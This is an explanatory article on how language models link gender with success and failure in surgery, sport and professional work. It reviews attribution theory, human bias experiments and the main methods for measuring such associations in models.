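# How language models link gender with success and failure in sport, medicine and professional work

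## What does it mean for a language model to link success or failure with a gender?

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting which words come next. ChatGPT and Google Gemini run on such models. People use them to draft match reports, letters of recommendation and performance reviews, which describe how well or badly someone did and usually give a reason. A model links success or failure with a gender when its text about the same achievement or mistake changes with the person's gender. It also does so when prompts leave the gender open and the model makes successful characters, or failing ones, one gender more often than the other.

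A language model first learns to link gender with success or failure by picking up patterns in its training text, an enormous collection of books, web pages and conversations. *Gendered by Design*, an explainer from GENDER.ED at the University of Edinburgh, points out that doctors in this text are more often men and nurses are usually women. The next stage is post-training, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes as refinement for specific tasks. Much of it is alignment training, in which the model produces answers, some are rated as better by people or under written rules, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers of the better kind more likely. After this training, a model that would have made every surgeon a man may write mostly about women surgeons.

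Whether a language model links success or failure with a gender seems to depend on the individual training run. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compares five reward models, the programs that score candidate answers during alignment training, and finds no common direction of gender bias among them. Developers' methods also keep changing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have recently made considerable gains by having models generate intermediate steps before a final answer. A finding about a 2023 model may therefore not apply to its successors.

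### Four questions about one surgeon

Suppose a surgeon performs a difficult operation, which goes well or badly, and somebody asks a model to write about it. Gender can make a difference to four things that discussions of "bias" often run together:

1. portrayal: whether the surgeon is a woman or a man, when the prompt did not specify;
2. rating: how good a surgeon the text makes this person out to be;
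3. attribution: the cause the model gives for the outcome, such as skill, preparation, an easy case or luck;
4. blame: whether the surgeon is at fault if the patient comes to harm.

A result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) studied portrayal in *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories* by having four models from the winter of 2023–24 write short stories about surgeons. The surgeon was "she" in 36% of the stories from GPT-3.5 and 80% of those from GPT-4, both above the 18% of surgeons who were women in US Census data. When the prompt asked for an *incompetent* surgeon, the share of women fell below 12% in every model.

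The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* cites work from the same period by Kaplan and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 wrote recommendation letters. Its letters for men contained more words for assertiveness, independence and achievement, while its letters for women relied on words for warmth. In the other study, GPT-3.5 put women in the operating theatre at twice their real rate, so it may favour women in one task and men in another. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different prompts.

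*Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution by giving models one-line outcomes and a choice of causes. One item fits the case of the surgeon. A named person "performed a challenging operation with excellent results", and the model chooses between high effort, high ability, an easy task and good luck. In the failure version, the person "made an error during a challenging operation", and the choices are low effort, low ability, a difficult task and bad luck. Nothing in either sentence favours any of the four causes, so a consistent difference between the answers for women and men has to come from the model.

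Blame is a moral judgement, and a model can assign it without giving a cause. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) changed the genders of the people in 11,270 everyday conflicts from an online forum where users decide who is in the wrong. Most of the models' verdicts stayed the same, but in all four models tested, most of those that changed did so in women's favour.

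### Attribution theory

Fritz Heider, who in 1958 founded the psychological study of how people explain events, observed that people trace the result of an action to "factors within the person and factors within the environment". Psychologists call this dimension locus, and they describe causes within the person as internal and causes outside the person as external.

Bernard Weiner and colleagues argued in 1971 that causes should be classified by stability as well as locus, because some internal and external causes last while others change. In *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, Weiner (1985) gives the example of someone who rows across a lake. They may have succeeded because the lake is narrow, which will still be true tomorrow, or because the wind helped, which it may not do again. Combining locus with stability gives the four causes that Raj and colleagues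 used.

A third dimension, controllability, came from the observation that a person can decide to try harder but not to be less tired, even though effort and tiredness are both internal and changeable. The table applies all three dimensions to the surgeon.

| Cause | The operation goes well | The operation goes badly | Locus | Stability | Can the surgeon control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | "She has gifted hands" | "She lacks the dexterity" | internal | stable | no |
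| Effort | "She prepared for weeks" | "She did not prepare" | internal | unstable | yes |
| Task difficulty | "It is an easy operation" | "It defeats most surgeons" | external | stable | no |
| Luck | "The bleeding happened to stop" | "A vessel burst without warning" | external | unstable | no |

Weiner acknowledges that the causes do not fit these categories neatly. Ability can grow with practice. People often treat effort as a lasting trait, as when they call somebody lazy or industrious, and some think of luck as something a person has. Weiner later suggested replacing the four labels with aptitude, temporary exertion, objective task characteristics and chance. In his account, the dimensions are fixed, but where a cause falls on them varies from person to person.

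The dimensions have held up fairly well. Weiner reviewed studies that looked for structure in how ordinary people sort or rate causes, and most of them found locus, stability and some form of control. In a later review, *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, he calls these findings "definitively replicable". Weiner is not a neutral judge of this, but Reisenzein (2014) thinks that probably no other theory of its kind has been tested so extensively.

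### Why "she worked hard" and "he is gifted" are different compliments

Both sentences credit the surgeon. A test that measures only whether the model attributes the outcome to the person or to something external will score them the same.

Ability and effort differ in stability, which affects whether people expect an outcome to repeat. According to Weiner's expectancy principle, people expect the same outcome again when they attribute it to a lasting cause, and are much less sure when they attribute it to a passing one, whether or not the cause is internal. A hospital director choosing someone for the next difficult operation can take "he is gifted" as a reason to expect another success, but "she worked hard" is a reason to expect one only if she works as hard again.

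After a failure, it is more favorable to blame a lack of effort than a lack of ability. "She did not prepare" leaves open a good chance that the next operation will go well, whereas "he lacks the dexterity" suggests that the next one will also go badly. Effort explanations are therefore not always a slight. It would be damaging for a model to explain women's successes by effort and their failures by lack of ability, because that combination implies that the failures will continue and leaves it doubtful that the successes will.

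The gap between the two compliments is probably smaller than the table implies, because Weiner notes that people who credit a success to hard work usually mean to work hard again, which makes effort look more stable after a success than after a failure. People also use different criteria to praise someone than to predict how well they will do next. Weiner and Kukla (1970) found in *An attributional analysis of achievement motivation* that people evaluated an outcome more favourably the more effort went into it, and less favourably the more able the person was. A hard-working surgeon may therefore be praised more warmly than a gifted one but be less likely to get the next big case.

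Researchers can't see much of this when they add effort and ability together, as Raj and colleagues do to compare internal with external causes. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two could reveal stereotyped patterns.

People's blame for a failure depends on whether they think the person could have controlled its cause. Weiner writes that people feel anger toward those who fail through laziness and pity toward those who fail through lack of ability. He cites a survey in which more than 85% of the episodes that had made people angry involved either a deliberate act they thought unjustified or an avoidable accident. People will therefore react differently to a surgeon who skipped the scans than to one whose hand began to shake, although both causes are internal. Reisenzein reports that 39 studies with nearly 8,000 participants mostly supported the related claim that anger makes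 people less willing to help and pity makes them more willing. Weiner adds that these links are common but not invariable.

Blame can also shift when the cause stays the same. Sharma and colleagues varied the gender of both the person judged and the person affected by the conduct. The affected person's gender mattered more, and models were more likely to condemn the same conduct when it affected a woman. The experiment did not involve surgery, but if the pattern holds there, a model's judgment of the surgeon would depend partly on whether the patient was a woman.

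### Agentic and communal language

A rating is often expressed in words rather than as a number. To analyse these words, researchers rely on the distinction between agency and communion, which the psychologist David Bakan introduced in 1966. Abele (2022), in *Agency and Communion as Fundamental Dimensions of Social Judgment*, describes agency as striving for goals, or "getting ahead", and communion as forming bonds, or "getting along". Agentic words present a person as acting, leading and achieving, while communal words present them as warm, helpful and cooperative. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, scored letters for would-be orthopaedic surgeons using word lists that class "confident", "leader" and "solved" as agentic and "compassionate", "empathetic" and "humble" as communal.

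"She took charge when the bleeding started" praises a surgeon for agentic qualities, and "she was a comfort to the whole team" praises her for communal ones. Abele reports research in which communal qualities better predicted how much people liked someone, while agentic qualities better predicted how much they respected that person.

Beliefs about women's and men's competence have diverged from beliefs about their agency, so using the two terms almost interchangeably, as some psychologists do, causes problems. The psychologist Alice Eagly and colleagues compared 16 US opinion polls from 1946 to 2018. By 2018, 86% of respondents thought women and men were equally intelligent, and those who saw a difference more often named women. But respondents still saw men as more ambitious and decisive, about as much as in the 1940s, and the belief that women are more compassionate had grown stronger.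 A text can follow the same pattern if it describes a woman surgeon as equal in skill to her male colleague but never shows her in command.

The women-are-wonderful effect, which gave Sharma and colleagues their title, is the tendency to evaluate women more favourably than men on social and moral qualities. They point out that it can exist alongside a stronger association of men with competence and dominance, since people seldom gain power by being likeable.

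### Stereotypes, defaults and yardsticks

An occupational stereotype is a shared belief that a job is typical of, or suited to, one gender. These beliefs vary from place to place. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, asked 695 adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who most often does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. American respondents said secretaries are mostly women, while Indian respondents said they are mostly men. The question measures only which gender people think is typical of a job, not which they think is suited to it, and someone can know that most surgeons are men without believing that they should be.

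Male default means treating a person or event as male when the text does not state a gender. It can occur without any stereotype about the particular job. Kazemi and colleagues found that eight models gave answers broadly in line with the local survey when asked directly who does what. When asked to write a video script or a film scene about someone in the same role, the models shifted towards male characters by more than half a step on a five-point scale. The shift was strong in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but small and statistically insignificant when the prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria were in English, so an English-only test would have missed most of it.

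Such a skew counts as amplification if it is larger than the skew in the human material used for comparison, so the answer depends on which material is used. The scripts were more male than the survey answers but about as male as real film and television, where roughly three in four characters are men. Similarly, 36% of GPT-3.5's surgeons were women, which is double the census figure but well below half.

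### How researchers isolate gender

The standard test uses gender-swapped pairs, which are two texts identical except for the gender of a person. If a model's answers to the two differ reliably, gender is the only thing in the text that can explain the difference. Mao and colleagues wrote thirty descriptions of a surgical applicant, each in two versions, one about "Hannah" and "she" and the other about "Eric" and "he". They then had ChatGPT-5.0 write a letter for each version. Agentic words made up 2.1% of the women's letters and 2.2% of the men's, and communal words made up 0.9% of both, so the gap that Kaplan and colleagues had seen in GPT-3.5 did not appear.

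How a prompt signals gender can matter as much as which gender it signals. The Hannah letters contained more personal pronouns, auxiliary verbs and words about communication than the Eric letters. When Mao and colleagues renamed every applicant "Alex" and changed only the pronouns, those three differences disappeared, but the letters for women now contained more words such as "dependable" and "loyal". Part of this change may be noise, because they made about thirty comparisons each time, which would produce one or two differences by chance alone, and they mention no correction for this. But names also carry associations with age, class and ethnicity that pronouns do not, so a study that relies on names, as Raj and colleagues' does, cannot fully separate these from gender.

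Nearly all of this research compares only two genders. Kazemi and colleagues concede that this does not reflect many people's lives, but explain that the labour statistics and media counts they needed for comparison have only two categories. Menz and colleagues left "they" out of their analysis because it was so rarely used for the doctors, surgeons and nurses in the generated stories. GENDER.ED notes that the training text may also mention gender-diverse people far less often than men or women. Little is known about what models write when a non-binary surgeon saves or loses a patient.

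## How do people explain the successes and failures of women and men?

Much of the research on this question goes back to *Explanations of Successful Performance on Sex-Linked Tasks* (1974), an experiment in which the psychologists Kay Deaux and Tim Emswiller had students judge a man or a woman who had done well at picking out objects hidden in cluttered pictures. The objects were either mechanical, which made the task masculine by the standards of the time, or household items, which made it feminine. The performance was equally good in both versions. Deaux and Emswiller predicted that students would attribute the success to skill when the person's gender matched the task and to luck when it did not.

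On the masculine task, students attributed the man's performance more to skill and the woman's more to luck. On the feminine task, the predicted reverse pattern did not appear.

If people attribute expected successes to skill and surprising ones to luck, a man who does well at a task associated with women, such as spotting kitchen utensils, should seem lucky, unless people expect men to do well at nearly everything. There is some evidence that people did expect this. *Ability or luck* (Hamilton and Lordan, 2023), a review of fifty years of experiments, notes that researchers in another early study could not find any occupation in which people expected women to do better than men.

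### What the pooled experiments show

Swim and Sanna (1996), in *He's skilled, she's lucky*, combined the numerical results of two decades of such experiments in a meta-analysis. The differences were small and mixed, as Hamilton and Lordan point out, so the findings are weaker than the title suggests. The best-supported idea was that people expect men to do better than women at masculine tasks, and that this expectation affects whether they choose a stable or an unstable cause. In the case of the surgeon, people would explain a woman's successful operation by a temporary cause and a failed one by a lasting cause, such as a lack of ability. Effort and luck are both unstable, so "she worked hard" fits this account as well as "she was lucky" does.

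Swim and Sanna also found that many experiments did not measure the causes independently. In some, participants divided a circle into slices for ability, effort, task difficulty and luck, so anyone who enlarged one slice had to shrink another. If participants thought a woman surgeon tried harder than a man but was equally able, their circles would still show a smaller slice for her ability. The size of nearly all the differences in the meta-analysis depended on whether the causes were measured independently. Effort was the only cause unaffected for both successes and failures, so the evidence about effort is more reliable than the evidence about luck. Tests of language models can have the same problem. When a model chooses among four causes, as in the test by Raj and colleagues, choosing effort more often for women means choosing another cause less often.

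Hamilton and Lordan, who looked only at explanations of success, found even less support for the skill-and-luck pattern. Only two of twelve experiments on gender, published between 1974 and 2009, found that people attributed women's success to luck more than men's. In one, students in India considered a woman bank manager luckier than a man in the same post, but a male personal assistant luckier than a female one, which is the full reversal Deaux and Emswiller had looked for. In the other, participants read job interviews with teachers, and the men among them saw more luck in the past successes of women who wanted to teach English, supposedly the feminine subject, and more effort in those of women who wanted to teach mathematics. By contrast, women managers in another of the twelve experiments read otherwise identical files on "Joan" and "David" and gave Joan more credit for ability.

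The count of two is slightly strict because it excludes an experiment about a successful young banker, in which race affected the result as well as gender. Participants attributed a white man's success more to ability, and less to effort or luck, than they did the success of a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man. In a blog post about the review, Hamilton overstates the evidence by writing that observers typically attributed women's success to luck. Two experiments out of twelve are too few to support that claim.

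Gender can also affect how people judge ability, effort and task difficulty without affecting how they judge luck. In *Those Who Are Number Two Try Harder*, one of the earliest experiments in the review, students read about a highly successful paediatrician or surgeon. Male students thought the woman doctor was less able than the man and had an easier task, while female students thought her task was harder. Both groups gave her more credit for effort, although the difference among male students fell just short of statistical significance.

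In other experiments, people rated work rather than explaining it. In 1968 the psychologist Philip Goldberg gave women identical articles signed either John T. McKay or Joan T. McKay, and they tended to rate John's more favourably. Researchers repeated the experiment many times with inconsistent results. The meta-analysis *Joan McKay Versus John McKay* (1989) found a negligible average difference between ratings of men and women, even after allowing for the rater's sex or the year of publication. But the results varied more between studies than chance would explain, so the near-zero average could mean that hardly anyone is biased or that biases in opposite directions cancel out.

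### When bias appears

Veronica Nieva and Barbara Gutek proposed in 1980 that the direction of bias depends on the situation. Bradley (1984), in *Sex bias in the evaluation of students*, summarises their three conditions. Bias grows when the criteria are vague and the evaluator knows little about the person. It tends to favour men on masculine tasks and may favour women on feminine ones. Evaluators also tend to prefer men among strong performers and women among weak ones.

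Bradley looked for gender bias in the marks given to real student projects. In four university departments, a supervisor who knew the student marked each project, and so did a second marker who knew the student less well but saw the name. When the two disagreed about the class of the mark, the second marker gave a mark further from the middle of the scale than the supervisor's to 15 of 24 men but 16 of 49 women. A fifth department hid the names from its second markers, and no such difference appeared there. The numbers are small, and the pattern for men did not hold in every department. Still, the study shows how an average can mislead. If strong men gain and weak men lose, the men's average may be no higher than the women's, even though able women are missing out on top marks.

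The psychologist Madeline Heilman's lack-of-fit theory explains why it should matter so much whether people see a task as masculine. People think of women as caring and not forceful, so they expect women to fail at jobs they think require forcefulness. Even when a woman's excellent result should correct this expectation, people can keep it by giving somebody else the credit. Heilman and Haynes (2005) call this attributional rationalization in *No Credit Where Credit Is Due*.

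In the first experiment, 60 students read about a man and a woman who had designed an investment portfolio together and scored 92 out of 100. Each student evaluated one of the two, using a sheet of detailed and very positive ratings. The ratings were identical, but half of the sheets were headed "Individual Assessment Form" and half "Group Assessment Form". Students who saw the individual heading considered the woman and the man equally competent and influential, while those who saw the group heading rated the woman lower on both. With about fifteen students in each condition, the size of the gap is uncertain, but two further experiments support the explanation that the woman received less credit when her contribution was unclear. The gap also closed when students learned that the task had been divided in a way that showed who did what, or when they had clear evidence of the woman's earlier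 competence.

Role congruity theory (Eagly and Karau, 2002) starts from the same mismatch and adds a second penalty, which comes from people's views about how women should behave, as well as how they do behave. A woman who leads forcefully may convince people that she is able but be disliked for her forcefulness, while a man who does the same violates no such expectation. The theory depends on people seeing leadership as masculine. Koenig, Eagly and colleagues tested this in *Are Leader Stereotypes Masculine?* (2011) by pooling three types of study, including 40 studies that compared people's image of a leader with their images of men and of women. All three types showed a masculine stereotype of leaders, though it had weakened over time.

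### Favour for women on moral questions

None of these theories implies that people have a low opinion of women in general. Around 1990 Eagly and Antonio Mladinic asked American students what they thought of women and men as groups. The students rated women more favourably, mainly because they saw them as warmer and more helpful. Psychologists first described the women-are-wonderful effect in these terms.

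The effect predicts that people will give women the benefit of the doubt on moral questions, such as who behaved badly in a quarrel, because warmth and consideration are relevant to those judgements. It predicts little about a badly managed portfolio. Whether it applies to a surgeon's error depends on whether people see the error as carelessness towards a patient or as a lack of skill.

### Newer experiments disagree

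In *Men have ability, women are lucky*, Disher, Guerra and Haeffel (2021) preregistered their hypotheses and gave 420 American adults short stories about a character with a woman's or a man's name. In one story, an ecologist tries to identify a squirrel in an area full of similar-looking prairie dogs. Participants thought the women and men equally knowledgeable and equally likely to be right. But on a slider from 0 (ability) to 100 (luck), they placed the women's answers at 58 on average and the men's at 50. Gender accounted for about 1% of the variation in these ratings.

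Disher and colleagues regard this as a covert bias against women that has outlasted open bias. That is plausible, but some of the eight-point gap may come from people excusing women's errors. The gap combines three versions of each story, and in one of them the character gets the answer wrong. For that version, participants used the same slider to choose between inability and bad luck, which is the kinder explanation for a mistake. In addition, participants who read about a woman failed the comprehension check more often, and the analysis left out everyone who failed.

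A much larger study found that people gave women more credit than men. Kelley, Hipp and Protsch (2024), in *Organizational commitments to equality change how people view women's and men's professional success*, surveyed a national sample of 3,229 people in Germany. Each read about a lawyer whom a large company had recently promoted, and rated from 1 to 7 how decisive intelligence and effort had been in the promotion. Separate ratings avoid the problem of the divided circle. When the company stressed uniform performance standards, respondents rated intelligence 0.70 points more decisive for a woman than for a man, and effort 0.60 points more. When the company was committed to women's advancement, the gaps shrank to 0.17 and 0.13, and neither was statistically significant.

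Kelley and colleagues think respondents believed that companies hold women to a higher standard, so a woman who gets promoted must be unusually good. If so, people who are surprised by a woman's success can explain it in opposite ways. Someone who doubts women's ability will look for an outside explanation, while someone who thinks women face unfair obstacles will take the same success as proof of talent. Kelley and colleagues did not ask about luck, and they studied promotions rather than test scores, so their findings do not refute Deaux and Emswiller. But the findings make it hard to claim that people today generally attribute men's success to skill and women's to luck.

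### What each account predicts for a language model

Language models learn from what people write, which may differ from how people answer in experiments. Shi and Morstatter (2026), in *Gender Attribution in Causal Beliefs*, extracted statements of cause and effect from English-language Twitter posts from three full days in 2022 and 2023. Posts that named a female cause were more often negative than posts that named a male one. The effects people attributed to women were more often emotional, such as love, tears and anxiety, while those they attributed to men included power, inflation and war.

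These posts are better evidence that people write about women and men as causes of different things than that they blame women more, so they may not contradict the women-are-wonderful effect, as they first seem to. The differences were subtle, and a program classified the mood of each post by its vocabulary, so a post about crying may count as negative even if its author blames nobody. The posts were also not specifically about achievement. In one, somebody traces their trust issues to their mother.

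If a model reproduces human judgements, the accounts lead to different predictions:

| Account | Prediction for a model trained on human text |
|---|---|
| Expectations about the task | On masculine tasks, the model explains women's successes more by effort or luck and their failures more by lack of ability. The gap shrinks or reverses on feminine tasks. |
| Lack of fit | In male-dominated work, the model gives women less credit for joint successes, unless the prompt makes clear what each person did. |
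| Role congruity | The model describes forceful women leaders as less likeable than men who behave the same way, even when it calls them equally able. |
| Higher standards for women | The model credits a promoted woman with more intelligence and effort than a promoted man, but less so if the employer favours women. |
| Women-are-wonderful effect | The model blames women less in moral conflicts, without consistently rating them as more skilled. |

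The first and fourth predictions conflict over whether a woman who succeeds in a man's field gets more credit for ability than a man does. Training text spans decades, so it probably includes writers who held each view. If Heilman is right, bias should be largest when a prompt gives no evidence about the person, as with the one-sentence outcomes Raj and colleagues used. A model that shows bias on such prompts might still treat women and men alike when it has a full record of their work.

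## How are these associations measured?

Researchers test predictions like these with five main methods. One examines the numbers a computer uses to represent words, and the other four examine what a model writes or chooses. The methods can give different results for the same model, so a claim about bias can depend on which one was used.

### Association tests on word vectors

A word embedding gives every word a vector, a list of numbers that depends on which other words tend to appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar their directions are, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

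Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned this into the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair one idea with another, and put the cosine in place of the reaction time. The test needs four lists of words. Two contain target words, for instance words for success (*X*) and words for failure (*Y*). The other two contain attribute words, here male words (*A*) and female words (*B*). The first step is to work out how much closer each target word *w* lies to the male words than to the female ones:

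*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = average of cos(*w*, *a*) over all *a* in *A* − average of cos(*w*, *b*) over all *b* in *B*

The second step compares the two target lists:

effect size = (average *s* over *X* − average *s* over *Y*) ÷ standard deviation of *s* over *X* and *Y* together

The test measures significance by splitting the target words at random into two lists of equal size and calculating how often this gives a larger difference than the original lists.

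Suppose "talent" has a cosine of 0.40 with "he" and 0.30 with "she", while "luck" has 0.32 with "he" and 0.37 with "she". The difference, *s*, is then 0.10 for "talent" and −0.05 for "luck", so the embedding links talent with men and luck with women. Caliskan and colleagues used real vectors, computed from 840 billion words of web text, and found that male names lay closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81.

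That is close to the maximum of 2, but effect sizes on this scale can be misleading. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, prove that with one word in each target list the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. In the invented example, dividing the difference of 0.15 by the standard deviation of 0.075 gives 2. The effect size would still be 2 if the two values of *s* were 0.001 and 0. The choice of attribute words can also reverse a result. Ethayarajh and colleagues found "door" significantly more male than "curtain" when they used "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they used "man" and "woman".

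Word frequency also distorts these measurements. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) examines a WEAT measure that seemed to detect anti-Black bias in text from different regions. The measure mostly reflected how rare Black names were in the text, because common words tend to lie closer to positive words.

Even a sound WEAT score cannot show whether an association reflects prejudice or fact. In the vectors that Caliskan and colleagues used, the association of 50 occupations with women correlated at 0.90 with the actual share of women in those jobs. The score also does not reliably predict behaviour. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found that WEAT scores do not correlate with bias in programs built on the embeddings. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static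 Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two kinds of measure had been testing different biases. When they matched the words, they found moderate to high correlations with some measures of behaviour and little or none with others. A WEAT result about talent and luck is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot would explain a win.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the test for chatbots. The model receives a shuffled list of career and family words and writes a man's or a woman's name, such as "Ben" or "Julia", next to each. The score is the share of career words that go to Ben, plus the share of family words that go to Julia, minus 1. Shares of 80% and 70% give 0.5, and an even split gives 0. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) reports that scores like this track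 models' decisions better than embedding measures do. But in that comparison, the word task and the decision were in the same prompt, so the model's answer to the word task may have influenced its decision.

### Counting the genders of characters

A more direct method is to ask for a character without specifying a gender and see what the model writes. *GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025), a collection of 14 tests or "probes", does this by requesting profiles of people in various occupations. A program identifies each character's gender from the pronouns, then computes the share of male characters and, separately, how closely the genders follow occupational stereotypes. Both figures are necessary because a model that wrote fifty nurses, all women, and fifty surgeons, all men, would produce equal numbers of each gender while following the stereotypes completely. To study success and failure, researchers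 add the outcome to the prompt, as Menz and colleagues did when they asked for incompetent surgeons.

Characters with no stated gender can distort the count. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites work by Gillespie, who found that leading models from Microsoft and OpenAI often avoided giving a gender to the subject of an ambiguous story. If a model writes 100 stories about a champion, and the champion is a woman in 30, a man in 10 and has no stated gender in 60, then women are 75% of the gendered champions but 30% of all champions. A study that drops the neutral stories without reporting how many there were could make a model that often leaves gender unstated look strongly skewed.

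The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, so a model that gives "she" a 55% probability and "he" 45% would write "she" every time. At a temperature of 1, which Pikuliak used, it would write "she" about 55% of the time.

### Choosing among four causes

Neither method so far measures attribution. The forced-choice test by Raj and colleagues does, using 400 one-line templates from ten areas of life, including sport, healthcare and the workplace. The researchers don't simply record which of the four causes the model picks, but read off the probability it gives to each. From these they compute the internal–external score:

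*d* = (effort + ability) − (task difficulty + luck)

The score runs from −1, when all the probability goes to the task and luck, to 1, when it all goes to the person. A high *d* is flattering after a success and unflattering after a failure. (Statisticians also use the letter *d* for an unrelated measure of effect size.)

Here is an invented example in which a man and a woman win the same race:

| Winner | Effort | Ability | Easy task | Good luck | *d* |
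|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Woman | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The man's score is (0.35 + 0.45) − (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.60, and the woman's is (0.60 + 0.20) − (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.60. By this measure the model treats them identically, although ability is the most likely explanation for the man's win and effort for the woman's. Grouping the causes by stability would show the difference. The stable causes, ability and an easy task, total 0.55 for the man and 0.30 for the woman, so the model's explanation gives less reason to expect another win from the woman.

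A second difficulty is that, for people on their own, Raj and colleagues tested whether each group's *d* differs from zero. Between 78% and 89% of the results remained significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. This shows that the models usually lean towards internal or external causes, but not that they lean differently for women and men. A claim about gender needs a direct comparison of the women's scores with the men's. In the example, both runners have a *d* well above zero, but there is no gap between them.

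Raj and colleagues also recompute *d* after adding a second person with the same outcome, and subtract the new score from the old one. If a winner's *d* falls from 0.60 to 0.40 when a second winner is added, the shift is 0.20, which means the first winner gets less personal credit. The main comparisons pair people of the same gender, so these shifts mostly reflect the influence of race, religion and nationality.

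The test can also miss explanations outside the four causes. Raj and colleagues give the example of Mary, who did not win a prize in a mathematics competition, perhaps because she never entered it. A model that could write freely might generate this explanation, or one involving unfair judges or a good coach.

### Scoring the words in letters and stories

The simplest way to measure associations in longer texts is to count words. The program LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) compares each word of a text with dictionaries for different categories and gives the percentage that falls into each. Mao and colleagues calculated their percentages of agentic and communal words in letters for surgeons this way. One of the GenderBench probes also counts words in reference letters, motivational letters and employee reviews, using lists of words that earlier researchers classed as stereotypically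 male or female.

Percentages are better than raw counts because a longer letter contains more words of every kind. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) also adjusts for length when comparing 67,200 stories that 16 models wrote for daughters and sons. Its measure, the log-rate ratio, is the logarithm of the ratio of one group's rate to the other's. If 2% of the words in women's letters are agentic and 3% in men's, the natural logarithm of 2/3 is about −0.41. Reversing the rates gives 0.41, and equal rates give 0.

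Word lists don't account for context. "She was never a leader" and "her supervisor solved the problem" both contain agentic words, but neither presents the woman as agentic. Scores for short texts are also unstable. At a rate of 2%, a 300-word letter has only six agentic words, so one more or one fewer changes the score by a sixth. Some of the lists Pikuliak used date back to 1974, and old lists miss stereotypes that a model expresses in newer vocabulary.

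An agency classifier avoids some of these problems. Researchers label sentences as agentic or communal and train a second model to predict the labels, so that it can take account of who did what. But the second model may have its own gender bias. If it rates "she ran the department" as less agentic than "he ran the department", it will give different scores to letters that are identical except for gender. Pikuliak avoids using models as judges for this reason, and because their results are hard to reproduce. Researchers can check for this bias by running the classifier on gender-swapped pairs before using it on real output.

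### Swapping the gender in ratings and choices

Gender-swapped pairs can also test how a model evaluates people, either by rating them one at a time or by choosing between them. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) used both methods with 22 models and 70 professions. In the choice test, each model received a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and chose the better candidate. It then received the same CVs with the names swapped. If one CV is stronger, it should win both times, giving the man and the woman one win each, so any departure from an even split over many pairs must come from the names.

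Comparing candidates directly and rating them one at a time can produce different results. In Rozado's study, the models chose women more often in direct comparisons, but the difference nearly vanished when they rated each CV alone from 1 to 10. Similarly, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when it did not have to compare people. When a model must choose between two nearly equal candidates, even a slight preference decides the outcome, while on a ten-point scale it can give both an 8. Results from one format therefore should not be used to predict results from the other. An employer's request for a shortlist is closer to a direct comparison, and a manager's request for a single performance rating is closer to rating a CV alone.

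A variant swaps the genders in a general claim instead of a CV. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether they agreed that male managers tend to be more effective than female managers, then asked about the reverse. Answers range from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the researchers flip the sign of the second answer before averaging the two. If a model answers 1 to both claims because it tends to agree with everything, its scores become 1 and −1, which average to 0, so it does not appear biased.

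A model that refuses to answer also gets 0, so Guey and colleagues report the share of neutral answers next to each score to help readers distinguish refusal from even-handedness. On this topic, 41% of the answers from one model, GLM-4.7 Flash, were neutral.

### Faults that the methods share

Names can signal race, age and class as well as gender, and a list of men's names may differ from a list of women's names in all of these. Caliskan and colleagues found that names typical of white Americans lay closer to pleasant words than names typical of Black Americans did. When Rozado replaced names with the labels "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and gave each label to men and women equally often, the gap between men and women disappeared. This confirms that the names caused the gap, but not that they did so by signalling gender. Adding a line that stated the candidate's gender made the gap slightly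 larger, which is stronger evidence that gender mattered. Pronouns also do more than signal gender, since adding "he/him" or "she/her" after a name improved the chances of both men and women.

The order of the options can affect a model's choice. The models Rozado tested chose the first candidate in the prompt 63.5% of the time. Swapping the names puts each gender first once, so this preference cancels out of the average, but the preference can still hide a real gender bias. A model that always chose the first candidate would pick women half the time and appear fair. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem if, for example, "ability" is always the first option, so GenderBench can shuffle the answers.

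Small changes to a prompt's wording can change the answer. Raj and colleagues compared "X, a [nationality]" with "X, who is [nationality]" and found that one model, Llama-3.3-70B, chose the same cause 80% to 99% of the time, depending on the nationality and topic. They take this as a sign of stability, but it also means that a trivial change in grammar altered up to one answer in five. Most GenderBench probes use only one template, so their scores could be partly due to its phrasing.

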